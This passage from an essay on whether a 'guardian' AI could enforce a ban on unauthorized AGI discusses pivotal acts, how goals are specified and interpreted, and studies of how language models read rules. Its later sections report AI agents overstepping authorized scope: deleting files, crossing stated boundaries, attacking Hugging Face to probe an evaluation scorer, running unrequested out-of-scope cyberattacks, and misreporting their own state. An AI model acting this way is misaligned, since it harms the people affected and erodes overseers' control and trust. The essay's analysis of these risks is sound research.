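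Small errors can also add up. To adapt one of his examples, suppose people have a 5 percent chance of raising a vital objection each time an AI consults them. Over 100 consultations, the chance that they raise it at least once is over 99 percent. But an AI that always predicts the most likely response will predict no objection all 100 times. It could avoid this by tracking the probabilities across consultations, but only if it knew the objection was possible.

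By the end, Yudkowsky and Christiano mostly agree that a pseudo-genie would work if its predictions were accurate. They disagree about how accurately the AIs worth building could predict people in the most critical situations, and whether the remaining errors would be ordinary mistakes or disasters. This matters for a guardian because it can't rely much on Yudkowsky's alternative of low impact. Preventing AGI worldwide would have an enormous impact, so people would have a great deal to check. If Christiano is right, a guardian good at predicting people should at least avoid killing them all. His argument offers less reassurance that it would judge correctly whether closing a particular laboratory is justified, because people who would all object to dying can still disagree about that.

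### A sample order

In an online discussion of how AI might turn out well, one participant suggested an order for a task-directed AI. In it, the user asks for the ability to shut down unsafe AI projects for the foreseeable future while disrupting the current world order as little as possible. It ends with "Interpret all of this in the way I intend."

This is better than "prevent unauthorized AGI" in one important respect, because the user asks only for an ability and people would still decide when to use it. If the AI supplied a switch that worked on any project, it wouldn't have to know which ones were unsafe, but the switch would also work on a rival company's safe project. To build a switch that worked only on unsafe projects, the AI would have to decide what "unsafe" means.

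"Disruption" needs a scale, just as the Gatekeeper's "interfering" does. The current world order also includes the AI race, which the user wants to stop, and some dictatorships that many people would be glad to see disrupted. Under the final sentence, the AI must resolve all of this by working out what the user meant. That takes less than a full account of human values, since the AI only needs to know one person's intentions about one instruction. But the user may have no intention about brain emulations, for example, or may intend something that others would find outrageous.

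One participant imagined a highly competent and cautious group of users. Another replied that the more an AI's work consists of separate tasks, the more the outcome depends on human judgment. Arbital makes a related point about moral hazard, that a sovereign's designers are tempted to abuse it mainly while building it, whereas a genie's users are tempted for as long as they have it.

### Could a guardian work one task at a time?

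An AI can finish painting every car pink, but a guardian's prohibition is more like an order to keep every car pink, so it lacks the advantage of having an end point. The other advantages of bounded tasks weaken too, because the guardian can't be limited to modest powers, it may have no time to consult anyone when a project is nearly complete, and the description of what is prohibited has to cover future inventions.

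Designers could instead divide the work into bounded tasks. A council might order the AI to inspect 200 named data centers by the end of March and report what it finds. After reading the report, the council might order it to disconnect one cluster without injuring anyone and then stop. The AI would not need a general definition of an AGI, because the council would decide which clusters to disconnect.

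The council would still have to decide what evidence is enough, how intrusive an inspection may be, and when a useful system is too dangerous to keep. But it could change its mind after each task and discuss new inventions after they were made. If the value judgments are going to be hard anyway, making them case by case seems much better than making them all before launch.

It would be slower, though. If a project could go from harmless to unstoppable in a day, a council that met every month would usually be too late. The council could authorize the AI to act alone in emergencies, but then it would need a rule for what counts as an emergency. It might also order a year of continuous monitoring and renew the order annually. Each order would be bounded, but 50 such orders would add up to 50 years of surveillance that no single vote had approved. And because the council could direct the AI at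 anything, control of the council would be extremely valuable.

### Pivotal acts and who may carry them out

A single task might be enough if its effects lasted. In alignment research, a pivotal act is an action that makes a huge and lasting positive difference to the future. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that whoever first has a sufficiently powerful AGI must use it for some act that stops others from building a deadly one. He says an AI too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak to do this.

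But burning all GPUs once would only delay AGI, because manufacturers could make more. A commenter on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* says the burning wouldn't be pivotal without some way to prevent new GPUs. The AI would then have to enforce a standing prohibition, and somebody would have to decide when to lift it.

Critch objects to a single laboratory planning such an act. He accepts that AGI could cause extinction, and that if the world allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably cause it eventually. But he denies that the first laboratory with a safe AGI should therefore destroy everyone else's hardware. Before the laboratory has an AGI, it will probably have other surprising capabilities, which it could demonstrate to influential outsiders to win support for regulation.

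His other objections are about the effects of the plan before anyone carries it out. A laboratory that intends to sabotage its competitors has to hire people willing to do that, and those people may not trust each other either. Competitors who learn of the plan will fear for their property and even their safety, so they may take more risks to finish first. A guardian's rule could have the same effect as soon as its designers announced it, even if every word had an exact physical definition. Critch does think humanity should develop ways to shut down dangerous hardware in emergencies, but he doesn't want AGI developers to be the ones planning it.

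A commenter doubts that demonstrations would lead to effective regulation, because governments still hadn't banned gain-of-function research, which can make germs more dangerous, even though people understand plagues much more easily than AI risk. The commenter also argues that a unilateral act is orders of magnitude more likely to succeed, even allowing for the hostility it would provoke. Critch doesn't refute this, because he never compares the two chances of success in detail, but his objections do show that any such comparison has to include the added danger from racing.

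Critch's follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), proposes that many institutions share the work. Its example is an "AI immune system", which would combine a far more secure internet with a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to disable equipment that seems to be running rogue AI. Different states and companies would build and install different parts, so the world wouldn't change all at once.

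Yudkowsky replies that this sounds less frightening than burning GPUs only because it is vaguer. He asks who would monitor all the computers, what would happen to countries that refused, and who would control the force used against them. Another commenter asks how the system would tell a rogue AI from a human hacker, an intelligence agency or a security researcher running an unannounced test. A system in the United States that wrongly detected a rogue AI in China might attack Chinese equipment. Sharing control among many institutions would make it harder for one laboratory to impose its own answers, but the institutions would still have to agree on what "rogue" means and how many false alarms to accept.

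## Can AI models learn the judgments from people?

People rarely define words such as "weapon" or "permission" before using them. Children learn the meanings from other people, and a guardian might do the same. On this view, a short prohibition still requires many value judgments, but nobody has to write them down, because an AI that has studied enough human speech and behavior can supply them.

### The Maverick Nanny

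The idea is older than today's language models. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) discusses a well-known story in which people tell a superintelligent AI to maximize human happiness and it puts everyone on a dopamine drip. He argues that the story is contradictory because the AI is so intelligent that nobody can stop it, yet it thinks benevolence could mean forcing people into something they violently oppose.

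Loosemore blames an assumption he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. Under this assumption, once the AI reaches a conclusion, it can't consider that its own reasoning may have gone wrong, even if its engineers protest. But a real superintelligence would know that its abstract concepts have blurry boundaries, that its probabilities contain errors, and that it has to cut its searches short. He predicts that it would notice that this knowledge conflicts with the doctrine and redesign itself to consider as much context as possible.

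Loosemore expects superintelligent AI to be a "swarm relaxation intelligence", in which huge numbers of simple elements adjust to each other until they satisfy most of the weak constraints between them. No single sentence states such a system's goal, so one badly worded sentence can't ruin it. Loosemore counts the world's roughly seven billion humans as working examples of this design, and he finds no human-level examples of the rival design, a logical machine with explicit goals. Language models are closer to the swarm design, since they are neural networks and contain no line of code that defines happiness.

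An online reply, *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, argues that Loosemore misdescribes his opponents. In Yudkowsky's version of the story, the AI listens to the protests, updates its beliefs, and understands that its programmers now consider the goal a mistake. It carries on because nobody gave it the goal of doing what its programmers want.

This answers much of Loosemore's argument, because an AI that doubts its conclusions still has the same goal. A chess program can be unsure how good its position is, but it still tries to win. Loosemore's point is stronger if the AI is uncertain about the goal itself. If a guardian's goal is to prevent whatever its designers meant by "unauthorized AGI", then a protest from the designers is evidence about the goal, and a guardian that ignored it would be reasoning badly. The dispute is then about whether designers can give an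 AI such a goal.

One suggestion is to have part of the program check each plan with the programmers. Yudkowsky objects that an AI told to maximize the programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains so that they approve. Loosemore asks why an AI that has to check before it acts would rewire anyone before checking. Both can be right, because they describe different instructions. Yudkowsky's AI treats approval as a score to maximize, and rewiring brains raises that score. Loosemore's AI must get approval before doing anything, so it would break its instructions if it rewired brains without approval.

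### Learning what a goal means

In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), the philosopher Steve Petersen argues that a superintelligence would have to learn any complex goal, however trivial the goal sounds. He takes the standard example of an AI that maximizes paperclips and asks what counts as a paperclip. Do staples count, or clips 20 nanometers long, or clips in a computer simulation? Does a clip count if nobody could use it because the AI has turned all the paper and all the people into clips? If a paperclip needs some chance of being useful, the AI becomes considerably less dangerous. Showing the AI a sample paperclip doesn't settle these questions, because it would still need to know whether other clips must match the sample's shape, its history or the dust on its surface.

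"Prevent unauthorized AGI" is at least as vague as "make paperclips", so by this argument a guardian would have to learn most of what its rule means. But Petersen sees a difficulty, which he names after David Hume. To learn, an AI needs a standard for telling when it is wrong. If it corrects its final goal by some standard, that standard was its real final goal all along. Without such a standard, the change is arbitrary and the AI hasn't learned anything.

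Petersen's solution is specificationism, the view that people often reason by filling in the details of a vague aim. For example, someone who wants to be happy can learn over many years what happiness involves for them, without starting from a precise goal that happiness serves. The standard for filling in these details is overall coherence among the person's beliefs and desires, so a goal that both required and prohibited very small paperclips would fail.

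One model he discusses, which Bostrom also describes, gives each possible reading of a goal a probability of being the right one and averages over the readings. If pᵢ is the probability of reading *i*, and Uᵢ(a) is how good action *a* would be on that reading, the AI chooses the action with the highest

Σ pᵢ × Uᵢ(a).

Suppose a guardian assigns 70 percent probability to a reading of "AGI" that excludes brain emulations and 30 percent to one that includes them. In invented units, shutting down an emulation scores −100 on the first reading and +20 on the second, for a weighted average of −64. Leaving it alone scores 0 and −50 respectively, for a weighted average of −15. The guardian therefore leaves the emulation alone, without having settled what "AGI" means.

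This is an attractive way to handle open texture, but the verdict depends on the probabilities and the scores. With probabilities of 30 and 70 percent, the averages would be −16 for shutting the emulation down and −35 for leaving it, so the guardian would shut it down. The model gets its probabilities from what Bostrom calls a value criterion, and Petersen says it is a mystery how anyone could specify one in detail. Requiring coherence doesn't settle the criterion either. Petersen acknowledges an objection from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who thinks a thoroughly coherent Caligula could set out to maximize suffering.

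### Barnett's claim about language models

Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI, argued after the release of GPT-4 that much of this problem was on its way to a solution. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, separates three things that people often run together:

- an AI can understand human values;
- people can have an explicit function, which they can consult, that gives the value of any outcome about as well as a person would;
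- an AI can care about what that function recommends.

An AI might understand human values and still lie about them or stay silent, so understanding alone doesn't give people a function they can use to judge outcomes. Barnett thinks GPT-4 came close to providing one, because anybody could ask it whether an outcome was good and usually get a sensible answer. He expected later models that also handled images to serve as an adequate "human value function", meaning one about as good as a person. He also pointed out that GPT-4 generally did what people meant instead of what they literally said.

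Barnett was arguing against researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, including Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger. In a 2017 talk, Soares called *Fantasia* a fairly realistic picture of AI. In the film, Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room. Barnett didn't expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically on such a task. He thinks the complexity of value shows that an AI has to learn what people want, but not that this is hard to learn.

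The usual reply, which Loosemore also received, is that "the genie knows, but doesn't care." Barnett accepts this and never claims that GPT-4 cares about human values. But he reads Bensinger's essay of that title as a warning about an AI that cares too much about the goal its makers wrote and pursues it against their intentions. If that reading is right, a better way to write the goal would help.

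Bensinger's essay argues that programmers can't ask a superintelligence how to program it, because they have to write its goal before it exists. But language models could discuss ethics years before anyone had a superintelligence, so a guardian's designers could consult such a model while they built the guardian, or build the model into its rule. Bensinger has said that he and Yudkowsky didn't predict that AI would be able to discuss ethics so early. In 2010, Yudkowsky praised a remark that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English." If that had been true, an AI able to interpret a rule would have arrived too late to help anyone write one.

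That would be real progress on specifying the rule, but as Barnett says, getting the guardian to follow the specification would remain a separate problem. His standard of "about as good as humans" also suits some judgments better than others. Nearly everyone agrees that the broom shouldn't flood the room, so a model can learn the right answer from almost anybody. But people disagree about nuclear deterrence and brain emulations, and predicting each person's opinion doesn't settle whose opinion the guardian should use.

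### When something searches for the model's mistakes

A model can judge ordinary cases well and still be dangerous as an AI's goal. Loosemore's paper describes an argument about this between Yudkowsky and Bill Hibbard, who had proposed building AI that learns to recognize human happiness. Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligence whose goal comes from a neural network trained on pictures of smiling people. It fills the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces because the network also classifies those as smiles. Hibbard replied that an AI able to control the galaxy could surely tell a smiley face from a human face.

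Yudkowsky answered that even a million training examples might not exclude every tiny face the AI could design. The AI might know the difference very well, but it would be maximizing the network's output.

Even very rare errors in a model of human judgment matter when an AI uses it to search for the best plan. Suppose the model judges 99.9999 percent of plans correctly, but the remaining one in a million are terrible plans that it scores above every good one. Someone who picks a plan at random will almost never pick one of these. By a rough calculation, an AI that examines 10 million plans will find about ten of them on average, and the chance that it finds none is less than 1 in 20,000. If it takes the plan with the highest score, it will almost certainly choose a terrible one.

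Mild optimization would reduce the danger, because the AI would stop before searching very far. A model that improves as the AI's searches become more powerful would also help, and so would having a person check unusual plans. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about whether errors in predicting people would be disastrous, and part of their disagreement is about how well such measures would work.

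This problem would arise both when the guardian searched for methods that its model of human judgment allows and when people who wanted to build an AGI searched for designs that the model classifies as harmless. These people would be less intelligent than the guardian, but they could study which projects it had stopped before choosing their designs.

### Do models agree with each other about a rule?

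*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025), from Peter Henderson's group at Princeton, tests how language models interpret written rules. It starts with a conversation in which GPT-4 controls an elevator under Asimov's Three Laws. The researchers told GPT-4 that a passenger had mentioned a virus and an order to stay indoors. When a couple asked to go to the lobby, GPT-4 locked them in the elevator to keep them safe. It later let them out because it judged that further confinement would do more harm than good.

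Their main experiment measures consistency between models. Five open models judged whether a chatbot's replies in real conversations with people complied with each of 56 rules from the published principles that Anthropic uses for its Claude models. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the tested conversations. For the rule that a reply must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one model disagreed in over 85 percent of them.

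The test of agreement was strict, because a single dissenter among the five models was enough to fail it. If each model independently departed from a shared answer 13 percent of the time, all five would agree in only half of the cases. The judges were also fairly small models, far weaker than the best models of 2026. The experiment didn't compare the models with people, so it doesn't show which models read a rule correctly.

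He and colleagues also told the models to read each rule narrowly or broadly. In the conversations where this changed the verdict, models given no such instruction usually gave the same verdict as under the broad reading. For the rule "minimize existential risks for humanity", they always did. This is worrying because a guardian's prohibition has a similar purpose, and a broad reading of it would cover more laboratories.

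Better wording helped a great deal. In a second experiment, one model judged replies under 12 different methods of interpretation, most of them based on principles that courts use. Another model rewrote the rules to reduce the disagreement between the resulting verdicts. The researchers measured disagreement by entropy,

D = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y),

where P(y) is the share of interpretations that give verdict *y*. D is 0 if all of them agree and 1 if they split evenly between two verdicts. The table gives averages over 5,000 conversations.

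| Original rule | Disagreement | Revised rule | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | Do not promote or condone them | 0.027 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity | 0.033 |
| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity | 0.016 |

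Most of the seven people who compared the old and new versions saw no substantial change in meaning. But the first revision replaces a duty to oppose torture with a duty not to support it. That change is acceptable in a chatbot, but a guardian whose only duty was not to support torture wouldn't prevent any. He et al. warn that greater consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule still does what its author intended.

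A larger study, *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025), used AI models to write requests that set two worthwhile values against each other, such as a user's wish for a confident sales pitch and the need for accuracy. Twelve models from four companies answered over 300,000 of these requests, and another model scored from 0 to 6 how strongly each answer favored each value. For more than 70,000 requests, the answers differed substantially across most of the models. The study measures how models behave and how consistent that behavior is between them.

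The study also tested five OpenAI models against the specification OpenAI publishes for how its models should behave. Three judge models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, decided by majority vote whether each answer complied. All five models broke the specification on 0.7 percent of the requests where they behaved most alike, and on 9.7 percent of the requests where they differed most. Zhang and colleagues argue that such cases often reveal a contradiction or ambiguity in the specification.

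The judges often disagreed. Across 5,000 answers, they flagged an average of about 40 percent as problematic, and pairs of judges agreed about 72 percent of the time. Judges who flagged answers at random at that rate would agree 52 percent of the time, since 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. The actual judges beat chance by about 20 percentage points out of a possible 48, which gives the study's agreement score of 0.42.

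In one case, a parent wanted a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 accepted an answer that provided it, because the answer contained no falsehoods. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected the same answer because the omissions made it inaccurate. A guardian would face the same question if it had to decide whether a laboratory had deceived the authorizing council by leaving something out.

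Zhang's team chose the requests because they were hard, so the figures overstate how often models disagree in ordinary use. A single model can also be inconsistent. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) asked models about 57 rules from OpenAI's specification, each presented both alone and in the full list. The models found violations less often with the full list. A guardian with this tendency would apply a prohibition more broadly when it stood alone than when it was part of a longer code.

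### Do models agree with people?

Models could agree with each other and still misunderstand what people mean. Some American judges have consulted language models about the ordinary meaning of legal terms, reasoning that the models have read so much ordinary language. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) compares models' answers with people's answers to similar legal questions. The two correlated at best moderately, which the paper concludes is too weak for courts to rely on. This is evidence against the idea that extensive reading is enough for models to learn how people understand words.

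People's judgments also depend on how someone presents a case. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports a study in which 20 people gave their immediate intuitions about deliberately ambiguous dilemmas. They favored breaking a rule about 57 percent of the time, and each of three kinds of added context made them more willing to break it. Arguments about consequences had the weakest effect. The models seemed to give more weight to explicit practical justifications and less to the emotional cues that moved people. The sample is small, but the result raises the question of whether a guardian should learn the answer people give before hearing the context or the one they give afterwards.

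A more conceptual paper, *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026), warns that if a court asks a model whether an ambulance is a "vehicle" under a ban on vehicles in a park, the model may choose one side of a dispute about values and present its choice as a fact about language, which the paper calls "normative smuggling". A human judge has to give reasons that other people can criticize or appeal, but a model's confident one-line answer may hide the dispute. A guardian that learned value judgments from people could hide them again in the same way, inside its own model.

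### Unclear boundaries and ignored ones

An agent that goes too far may have misunderstood its instructions, or understood them and gone ahead anyway. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes breaking an explicit prohibition from crossing an implicit red line, such as by taking a risky step without asking for confirmation. An unclear boundary is a plausible excuse for crossing an implicit line, but a much weaker one for breaking an explicit prohibition. The paper also describes drift, in which each step seems reasonable to an agent trying to do a good job, but the steps together exceed what anyone authorized.

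Unstated boundaries cause some failures. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tests whether programming agents given harmless tasks do more than the tasks require. The paper reports that when the prompt stated the limits, agents only had to follow them, so the test no longer measured whether they could infer a boundary. In one example, three of four agents destroyed an old configuration file. A reasonable explanation is that they misunderstood what the user wanted.

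*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies failures that users reported. Doing things outside the intended task made up 7.5 percent of them, taking consequential steps without asking made up 4.2 percent, and asking needless questions made up only 1.2 percent. Users may be more likely to report a deleted file than an extra question, and the figures don't separate unclear instructions from ignored ones.

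*ScopeBench* (2026) comes closer to separating them. It uses 30 security exercises that an agent can't complete without crossing a stated boundary. Agents crossed it in an estimated 13 to 66 percent of runs, depending on the model. Because the instructions included the boundary, the agents probably knew about it in most of these cases, though they could still have misjudged whether a particular step crossed it. The benchmark reports ability separately from obedience, so a weak model doesn't look safe just because it never got near the boundary.

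A model can obey a limit without understanding it. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) tested agents that had technical permission to do more than their users had delegated to them. The agents exceeded their assignment only if the forbidden option appeared on their list of possible actions. A competitive goal led them to exceed it, and a stated payoff made them do so more. Some newer models declined, but not reliably, and for reasons unrelated to the limits of their assignment. Software outside the model could block the harmful actions, although agents could still misreport their own state. A guardian's designers would have trouble making such a control strong enough to hold a superintelligence.

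Events outside these benchmarks are harder to interpret. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. This suggests that pressure to do well on the test mattered more than a misreading of the rules, but it doesn't show how the agents understood the rules.

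The UK's AI Security Institute later tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its authorized scope in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, so the increase doesn't prove that Astra was more willing. The percentages also don't show whether the model recognized the targets as off limits. They do show that the problem persisted despite the model's greater ability.

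OpenAI canceled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). The public account is consistent with a model that sometimes misunderstands its limits or with one that understands them but sometimes ignores them.

Barnett may still be right that language models usually do what their users intend. But *ScopeBench* gives good reason to think that an agent can know about a boundary and still violate it, especially if the boundary blocks its goal.

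### Is a narrow rule still simpler?

If a guardian already has a good model of human judgment, a narrow prohibition loses much of its advantage in simplicity, because the length of a rule depends on what its interpreter knows. Suppose, with invented figures, that designers writing by hand would need 10 million bits to specify human values in full and 2 million to specify everything that "prevent unauthorized AGI" forbids. If the AI already had the model, they could instead tell it to govern as people would want, or to prevent unauthorized AGI as people would understand it. Each instruction might take a few hundred bits, and the prohibition could easily be the longer of the two.

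The prohibition could still be safer because the guardian would make fewer decisions. Suppose a sovereign makes a million important decisions a year and its model is wrong on 0.1 percent of them, which is 1,000 mistakes. A guardian that makes 10,000 decisions with an error rate of 1 percent makes 100 mistakes. Its error rate would probably be higher than the sovereign's, since it deals with new inventions and people trying to fool it. At 10 percent, it would make as many mistakes as the sovereign.

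Both instructions also leave open whose judgments the model should learn. The narrow rule raises this problem on fewer subjects, but people disagree strongly about AGI and weapons.

The designers could keep the prohibition as the guardian's only reason to act, and use the model of human judgment only to rule out methods. A mistake in the model would then matter only if it allowed a terrible way of stopping an AGI, and it could never give the guardian a reason to redesign schools or marriages. This seems better than a bare prohibition and less dangerous than letting the model control everything. But eventually a laboratory might be about to build an AGI when every method that could stop it was forbidden. The guardian would then face the same situation as the agents in *ScopeBench*, and its designers would be relying on it to let the laboratory finish.
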